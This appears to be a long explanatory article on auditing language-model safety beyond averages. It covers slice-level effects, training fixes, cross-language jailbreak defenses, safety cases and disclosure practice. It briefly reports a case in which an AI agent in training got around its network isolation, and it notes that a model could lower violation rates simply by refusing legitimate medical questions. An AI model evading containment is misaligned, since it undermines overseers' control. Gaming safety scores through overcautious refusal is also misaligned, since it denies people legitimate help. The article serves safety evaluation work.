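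A version of the robust method with a different loss was tested on Gemma 2B, a small open model, using survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. It improved accuracy for the worst-performing country and narrowed the gaps between countries. In simulations where groups had equal size but different preferences, weighting groups by size had no effect, while the robust method still helped the worst group. The robust method offers little when groups are similar in both size and difficulty. None of these experiments measured safety violations, so they are only indirect evidence that the method would fix the failures in the audit's slice.

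Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used method with the same initials, compares the rewards of several answers to one prompt. Its "groups" are these sets of answers, so it doesn't solve the problem of failures in small groups of inputs. According to *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026), the comparison can bias training toward majority preferences.

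### When safe answers offset unsafe ones

Some developers train for helpfulness subject to a limit on average harm. A cost model gives each answer a score $C(x,y)$, which is positive if the answer is unsafe, and training keeps the average score at or below zero. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can meet this limit and still give unsafe answers. For example, if one answer scores −10 and another +5, the average is −2.5. The paper calls this "safety compensation". It is a form of cancellation, in which an overcautious answer to one user offsets a dangerous answer to another.

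Their method requires $C(x,y) \leq 0$ for every prompt and answer. To enforce this, it replaces the average cost with the penalty

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(C(x,y),\, 0)\big],$$

in which a very safe answer counts as zero and can't offset anything. In the example, the average inside the penalty is +2.5. During training, the algorithm separates safe answers from unsafe ones. It trains only for helpfulness on the safe answers, and for both helpfulness and lower cost on the unsafe ones. The multiplier $\lambda$ keeps rising, up to a cap, as long as any unsafe answers remain.

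The table gives results for Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. The last column gives GPT-4's evaluation on a mostly different set of prompts.

| Training | Average cost | Safe answers, cost model | Safe answers, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Average constraint (SafeRLHF) | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Per-prompt constraint | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

With the average constraint, the model stayed well within its limit, but 23% of its answers were unsafe. The per-prompt constraint did much better, but the scores in the middle columns came from the same cost model that provided the training signal, and GPT-4 still judged 31% of answers unsafe.

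The new penalty prevents cancellation but not dilution, because it is still an average over prompts. If the only unsafe answers were the 42% of answers that were unsafe in the audit's low-resource slice, each with a cost of 5, the average inside the penalty would be 0.0042, and $\lambda$ would grow about 600 times more slowly than in the two-prompt example. A developer would probably need to oversample the slice as well.

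### Defenses that don't carry over between languages

A remedy that works in English may fail in the language where the problem occurs. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, tested two defenses on six models in ten languages. One was an instruction to the model to check its own answers, and the other was a separate filter. Neither involved retraining the model.

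On 200 plainly worded harmful requests, the instruction reduced GPT-4o's unsafe answers by at least 90% in every language, from rates of 8% or lower. The smaller models' results were inconsistent. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the unsafe rate fell from 17% to 3% in Swahili but rose from 11.5% to 27.5% in English. For Llama 3.1 70B, it fell from 14% to 1.5% in German but only from 12.5% to 11% in Chinese. Across all the tests, the languages in which answers were least safe without the instruction tended to remain the least safe with it.

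The researchers trained the filter on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. On new answers from that model, the best versions caught over 90% of the bad ones, and about 15% of the answers they flagged were acceptable. On other models' answers to the same kind of request, one of the best versions caught 89% of the bad ones, but 45% of the answers it flagged were acceptable. A developer therefore has to test a defense separately for each model and language. Retraining may carry over better, but these results are not evidence that it does.

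### Fixes that move the problem

Retraining to reduce failures in one group can increase them in others. Suppose retraining cut the violation rate in the audit's low-resource medical slice from 42% to 2% but raised the rate on ordinary prompts from 0.1% to 0.2%. If every user made the claim, the change would prevent 800 violations per million inputs and cause 990 new ones. The developer should know about this trade-off, but might still accept it if the medical violations were more severe.

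Group DRO can hide such a trade because its objective depends only on the worst group. If the low-resource slice improved to 5% and remained the worst, English medical prompts could deteriorate from 1% to nearly 5% without changing the objective. This would add about 320 violations per million inputs. Ramesh and colleagues therefore suggest a setting that balances worst-group against average performance. Another option is to use several models. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) chose among chatbots at random, with probabilities that favored those that did well in poorly served groups. This raised the win rate in the worst group and modestly lowered it in the best groups.

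A failure can also remain in a group that nobody labeled. The model might learn to be careful when a user writes "I am a doctor" but remain unsafe when the user claims to be a pharmacist. Broad labels sometimes give enough protection. On CivilComments, a model trained with group DRO using four broad groups had 12.5 points higher accuracy in the worst of 16 narrower groups than a model trained the ordinary way.

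But group DRO protects against changes in the sizes of groups, not in what they contain. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) adds protection against two changes within groups. It trains on slightly altered versions of the prompts' embeddings and allows for some of the recorded preferences being wrong or changing. It reports results as good as or better than those of earlier robust methods in several tests with changed data. For a simplified model, it proves a bound on the parameter error that is roughly inversely proportional to the fourth root of the smallest group's size. Halving the bound would therefore take 16 times as much data, or 3,200 prompts for a slice that now has 200.

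### Checking a fix

An auditor can measure the effect of a fix by running the same prompts through the old model and the new one. These should be fresh prompts from the slice, not paraphrases of the training prompts, which the new model may have memorized. If 200 independent prompts with the claim produce four violations in the new model, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 5%, clearly below the old model's 42%. The auditor should also run the prompts without the claim. If the fix lowered the violation rate from 42% to 10% with the claim and from 2% to 1% without it, the claim would still add 9 percentage points.

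The next slices to test are the adjacent ones, which differ from the repaired slice in one respect. In the audit, these include English medical prompts, non-medical prompts in the same language, medical prompts in related languages, and prompts in which the user claims to be a nurse or pharmacist. English medical prompts need particular attention because the claim in the repaired slice made the model safer there before the repair, and a model trained to distrust that claim could lose this benefit. A random sample of ordinary prompts is also necessary, since even a small rise in failures there can outweigh the gain in the repaired slice.

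Finally, the auditor has to check that the model hasn't lowered its violation rate just by refusing more prompts. If the new model refused 90% of prompts in the slice and otherwise behaved as before, its violation rate would fall from 42% to about 4%, but most people with legitimate medical questions would get no help. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that it remains difficult to train a model for safety without losing some general ability. Average helpfulness scores, such as those Peng and colleagues report, can miss a loss confined to one slice.

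The auditor should therefore run harmless medical questions in the low-resource language through both models, with and without the claim, and have native speakers judge whether the answers are useful. With 200 such questions, the standard error is about 3 points, small enough to detect a rise in refusals from 5% to 15%.

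## What a safety case should report beyond averages

After the tests and any repairs, somebody has to decide whether the model is safe enough to release. In several dangerous industries, the person making that kind of decision reads a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Their use has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings, and AI developers have begun to write them too.

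### From evidence to claim

A safety case splits one broad claim into narrower ones until there is evidence for each. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about cyberattacks. The broad claim is that deploying an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The two narrower claims are that the system wouldn't help people carry out conventional attacks "in any realistic setting" and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

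An average over settings can't establish the claim about conventional attacks, because a single realistic setting in which the system helps attackers would refute it. Feakins and colleagues criticize the claim about new attacks because evidence is attached to it directly, with no argument for why that evidence is enough.

An average is most misleading when a safety case omits the argument connecting it to the conclusion. In the invented audit, the evidence might be that the profession claim raised the violation rate by 0.04 points across all inputs, with an interval that includes zero. The developer wants to conclude that the model stays safe when users claim to be professionals. That conclusion follows only if people use the model roughly as the test assumed, nobody seeks out the prompts where the effect is largest, and safer answers to English medical questions make up for more dangerous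 ones in the low-resource language. Readers can challenge these assumptions if the developer writes them down instead of reporting only that the feature has no significant effect.

### What averages are good for

The average is the right measure when the mix of inputs is stable and every violation does the same harm. The expected number of extra violations is then the number of requests times the average effect, whichever slices they come from. At a million requests a day, an average effect of 0.04 percentage points means 400 more violations a day if every user makes the claim.

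Averages also account for trade-offs. The repair described earlier prevented 800 violations per million inputs in one slice and caused 990 elsewhere. The average correctly shows a loss, while anyone who watches only the worst slice would see a success. An auditor who has fixed the mix of inputs in advance also can't improve an average by choosing which slices to show.

Even so, a developer who cares about total harm should report the interval for the average effect rather than summarize it as "no significant effect." The random sample of 10,000 pairs gave an interval from about −0.07 to +0.15 percentage points. At a million requests a day, that means between about 700 fewer violations and 1,500 more.

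These assumptions often fail, though. If the low-resource medical slice grew from 0.2% to 2% of inputs, as in the earlier launch example, the 400 extra violations a day would become 7,600. Attackers also don't send a typical mix of prompts. A thousand requests with the claim would produce about two violations at the average rate, but 420 if they all came from the low-resource medical slice.

Violations can also differ in severity. Suppose the low-resource medical slice were half its size, with 400 more violations a day in that slice and 400 fewer among English medical prompts. The average effect would be zero. But if a bad answer did twice as much harm in the low-resource language, perhaps because its speakers have fewer doctors to ask, the net harm would equal that of 400 extra English violations a day.

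A severity-weighted average would fix this, but few testers have weights they can defend. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. Weights also can't settle whether safer answers for English speakers make up for more dangerous answers for other people. That is a moral judgment, and testers who report only an average make it without saying so.

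### A claim that can fail

"No significant effect" is also too easy to support, because a test with ten prompts will almost always find nothing significant. A more useful claim has this form:

> With 95% confidence, the feature raises the behavior by no more than x points in every slice that the listed characteristics can describe and that makes up at least a fraction α of inputs.

The average effect in any such slice is at most the worst-share effect $W(\alpha)$, so the auditor can support the claim by showing that the upper end of the interval for $W(\alpha)$ is no higher than $x$. A small test will usually have too wide an interval to show this, which puts the burden of proof on the developer.

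Suppose the auditor divides 10,000 pairs among the three slices to measure the average as precisely as possible, and each estimate happens to equal the true value. The listed characteristics are topic and language, the auditor knows the slice shares, and $x$ is 1 point.

| Share α | Worst-share effect (points) | 95% interval | The claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.04 | −0.05 to 0.13 | Supported |
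| 10% | 0.8 | 0.64 to 0.96 | Supported |
| 8% | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.2 | Undecided |
| 1% | 8 | 6.6 to 9.4 | Refuted |
| 0.2% | 40 | 33 to 47 | Refuted |

All five rows come from the same 10,000 pairs. An auditor who looked only at the overall average would have reported "no significant effect", because its interval includes zero. Yet the refuted rows cover real slices of the inputs. Prompts in the low-resource language make up 1% of inputs, and medical prompts in that language make up 0.2%.

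The auditor has to fix α, $x$ and the characteristics before seeing the results, or the developer can pick the row that passes. Barrett and colleagues describe developers as choosing between a stronger claim, which is worth more, and a weaker one, which is easier to believe. A smaller α or $x$, or a longer list of characteristics, makes the claim stronger.

Showing that an effect is small takes more data than finding a large one. If the violation rate in a slice is 2% and the profession claim truly makes no difference, the auditor needs roughly 100 pairs for an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the effect is below 5 percentage points. Showing that it is below 1 percentage point takes about 2,400 pairs.

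An auditor who wants to show that the effect is within the 5-point limit in each of 50 slices doesn't need the usual correction for multiple tests, because the overall claim passes only if every slice does. A dangerous slice still has at most a 5% chance of passing. But with more slices, it's more likely that a harmless one will fail by chance. To keep an 80% chance that all 50 pass, the auditor needs about 285 pairs per slice.

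### The minimum report

The report should identify the exact system tested, including the developer's instructions and any filters. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that use the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a violation rate measured on one may be wrong for the other.

The slices the auditor chose in advance come next, with the mix of inputs in the test beside the mix expected in use. For the last column, we assume a million requests a day, 2% of which include the profession claim.

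| Slice | Share of test | Share of use | Pairs | Effect (points) | 95% interval | Extra violations a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 93.5% | 99.0% | 9,348 | 0 | −0.09 to +0.09 | 0 (−18 to +18) |
| English medical | 4.4% | 0.8% | 435 | −5 | −7.4 to −2.6 | −8 (−12 to −4) |
| Low-resource medical | 2.2% | 0.2% | 217 | +40 | +33 to +47 | +16 (+13 to +19) |
| All, weighted by use | | | 10,000 | +0.04 | −0.05 to +0.13 | +8 (−11 to +27) |

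A reader needs both mixes to check the weighting. Most of the uncertainty about the daily total comes from ordinary prompts, because even a tiny effect would add up across them. The safety case should also include the table of worst-share effects and the characteristics it is based on.

The intervals in the last column cover only sampling error, and a forecast can miss by much more, as OpenAI's did for calculator hacking. Yu and colleagues suggest using safety margins, as engineers do, and treating a measured failure rate as a lower bound on the rate after release. With a fivefold margin, the forecast for the low-resource slice would be 80 extra violations a day instead of 16. Failures that never appeared in the test need a separate line for each slice, with either a forecast from elicitation probabilities or a zero-failure bound.

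A safety case should report the judge's accuracy for each slice, next to the effect measured there. Suppose people scored all the medical answers. On English prompts they found 30 violations, of which the judge model had flagged 29. In the low-resource language they found 95, of which the judge had flagged 33, along with 34 safe answers. Using the judge alone, the auditor would have reported an effect of about 10 points in that language. A single accuracy figure for the whole test would hide the judge's errors there almost completely, since over 90% of the answers come from ordinary prompts.

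For slices that nobody named, the report should describe the data the auditor searched, the search method, and how many planted slices the search recovered. For example, an auditor might search 10,000 random prompts from the logs and find nothing beyond the known slice. Suppose the same search had recovered 18 of 20 planted slices with a share of 0.2% and a 40-point effect (95% interval 68% to 99%), but only 5 of 20 when the effect was 10 points (9% to 49%). The empty result would then be fairly good evidence against another slice as bad as the known one, but weak evidence against a slice with a 10-point effect.

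A safety case should describe known gaps specifically enough for readers to tell whether their own use falls into one. A clinic in Nairobi could check its use against "We tested no conversation longer than one message, no mixture of languages, and no claimed profession except doctor", but not against "Further testing is needed". Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks in the review by Yu and colleagues documented their blind spots explicitly.

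#### What would reopen the case

Feakins and colleagues stress that a safety case should stay in use from the start of development until the system's retirement. The report therefore ends with a list of events that would make the developer review the case again: a new model version, a change to the instructions or filters, a launch in a new country, or the discovery of another slice.

Some triggers for reopening the case can be numbers. In the invented audit, the claim about slices of 10% or more holds by a small margin. If the low-resource medical slice grew from 0.2% to 0.25% of inputs, $W(10\%)$ would reach the 1-point limit. The upper end of its interval would reach that limit at about 0.21%, so a small change in who uses the product would reopen the case. Monitoring the answers is also practical, because only about 40 requests a day come from this slice with the claim attached, and native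 speakers could read every answer.

Each trigger needs a responsible person and a deadline. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes a case from September 20, when an OpenAI agent in training got around its network isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the job. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent barriers.

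### Doubts that remain

A complete report still leaves the decision-maker wondering how much to believe. Barrett and colleagues apply a method called Assurance 2.0, in which critics look for *defeaters*, reasons why part of the argument might be wrong. The developer answers each one by changing the system or the case, and some doubt usually remains. If $d_i$ is the doubt left about part $i$, there are two ways to combine them:

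$$\text{confidence} = 1 - \sum_i d_i \qquad\text{or}\qquad \text{confidence} = \prod_i (1 - d_i).$$

The product formula assumes that the parts are independent, while the more cautious sum formula does not. Under either formula, 95% confidence in a fragment of the cyberattack case with just seven parts required 99.3% confidence in each part.

The invented audit could easily have seven parts: the forecast mix of inputs, the rules for sorting prompts, the scoring, the sampling, the search for unnamed slices, the forecast of daily volume and the monitoring. An auditor who was 95% sure of each part would be only 65% to 70% sure of the whole audit. The 95% intervals in the tables cover only one of these parts.

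Several independent arguments for the same claim would help. If two methods each had a 10% chance of missing a dangerous slice, and their errors were unrelated, they would both miss it only 1% of the time. In practice the errors are often related. For example, if a list of slices and an automated search both start from last month's logs, they will both miss a language that nobody used that month.

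Numbers like 95% for "the forecast mix is right" are mostly judgment, and Barrett and colleagues concede that credible figures are hard to get. They still find it useful to estimate them, because the estimates show developers which doubts to tackle first. They rank defeaters by how much each would reduce confidence, whether it would break the argument's logic, how likely it is to be true, and how much work it would take to resolve. In the audit, checking the judge in the low-resource language ranks near the top, because an error there could hide most of the effect and a few native speakers could find it in days. Ruling out a secret phrase that makes the model misbehave would matter just as much, but the work might never be finished.

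Some critics doubt that safety cases are worth writing. According to Feakins and colleagues, the alignment researcher Greenblatt argues that writing one is bad for people's thinking, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Safety engineers have a similar worry about "paper safety", their term for documents that merely confirm what the company had already decided. Feakins and colleagues think developers should address this by managing risks throughout development instead of arguing for safety at the end. Falsifiable claims also help, as do outside critics, whom Barrett and colleagues recommend.

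### What developers disclose now

Published tests mostly lack the information such a report would need. In the review by Yu and colleagues, 79% of benchmarks relied mainly or entirely on the share of answers that passed or failed, usually without an interval. Although 94% acknowledged uncertainty, most did so with a disclaimer. One benchmark combined very different kinds of harm into a single attack success rate. When Yu and colleagues weighted failure rates by how common each kind of prompt is in real use, they found that systems with similar scores could differ tenfold in implied risk.

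Developers' system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, are more detailed but uneven. Anthropic's April card for Claude Mythos Preview gave results for seven languages and reported a weakness on drug requests that was not apparent from the overall score of near 98%. The summary of its later card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the model's safeguards performance as comparable overall to Claude Sonnet 4.6's, but the two models could still differ greatly on individual slices.

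OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for challenging prompts, users under 18, single-message and multi-turn jailbreaks, and simulated conversations about mental health. It also forecasts misbehavior by replaying the company's internal coding work. These divisions are useful, and several match the slices an auditor would choose in advance. But a failure rate for each group, even with an interval, can reveal only error slices. To find effect slices, a developer has to report what happens in each group when a feature changes.

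Updating an earlier assessment saves work, but the update carries over any slice that the assessment missed and, if the users have changed since then, an outdated mix of inputs. The November cards illustrate this difficulty. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) opens with a change log, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary by Mowshowitz (2026), describes part of Anthropic's latest card as a "delta", an update to an earlier risk assessment.

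Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes closer to a safety case. It argues from numbered claims and separates pervasive misalignment, which is present everywhere, from misalignment that depends on context. It claims that severe, undetected pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that the *expected harm* from context-dependent misalignment is low. Expected harm is an average over contexts, so the second claim could be true even if the model behaved very badly in a rare one. The report acknowledges in its limitations that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

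OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and argues that every frontier reinforcement learning run should require structured safety documentation before it continues. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜 on these guidelines, describes the checks. Someone from another team writes a dissent looking for flaws in the argument, and the training team has to respond. Each senior reviewer can veto the run. If a new problem might invalidate the case, the company starts a plan to pause every affected run.

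In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's layers of protection from training to public release. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. Together with the September guidelines, these reviews partly answer Feakins and colleagues' complaint that AI safety cases begin only when a model is finished. The dissenting author would also be well placed to ask which slices the evidence leaves out, though the format doesn't guarantee that anyone will.

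Legal duties focus on the largest risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which explains how the company's practices fit the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a Californian law, covers catastrophic and systemic risks. A 40-point effect on help with biological weapons would clearly fall within its scope. The same effect on unsafe medical answers in one language might not, even if it mattered greatly to the people who speak that language.

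### What to publish and what to show a reviewer

A precise description of a weak slice can help people misuse the model. For example, if the violation rate rose from 2% to 42% when users claimed, in a particular language, to be doctors, publishing that finding would show readers how to elicit violations.

The risk of reporting the exact slice depends on who wants the bad answer. If the violations are wrong doses given to honest doctors, an attacker gains little from the report, and the doctors badly need the warning. If they are instructions for making a pathogen, few honest users need to know which language to avoid. For severe misuse, the developer has good reason to withhold the exact combination until there is a fix, because publishing it saves attackers the search. This holds even though attackers may find the slice anyway and researchers have already published that safeguards can be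 weaker in low-resource languages.

The developer can still publish a good deal. Worst-share effects are useful here because they don't name the slice. The table above tells readers that some 0.2% of inputs has a 40-point effect, which is enough to show that the average is misleading. The developer can add how many slices failed, how severe the harm is, what protections are in place and when the full results will come out. (The list of characteristics may give too much away if it is short, and would then have to stay private as well.)

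A reviewer under a confidentiality agreement should also get the names of the slices, the prompts and answers, the human scores, and enough access to run new tests. Reviewers need to choose some slices themselves and plant others to test whether the search finds them, since a developer could otherwise show them only the slices that passed.

The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an example of this order of events. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, got access to OpenAI's model on October 26, including versions with some safeguards turned off. One early version, without the separate filters, rarely refused requests about evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on October 30, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. OpenAI released the model on November 17, and SecureBio published its summary on December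 2. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so a reviewer who could test only the finished product would have missed the weakness.

Private review could let a developer keep an embarrassing slice secret indefinitely. A fixed publication date limits this risk, with extensions only if the reviewer agrees that the danger remains. The developer can also publish a cryptographic hash of the full report on the day of release, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the document. When the report appears, readers can use the hash to check that it is the one the reviewer saw.
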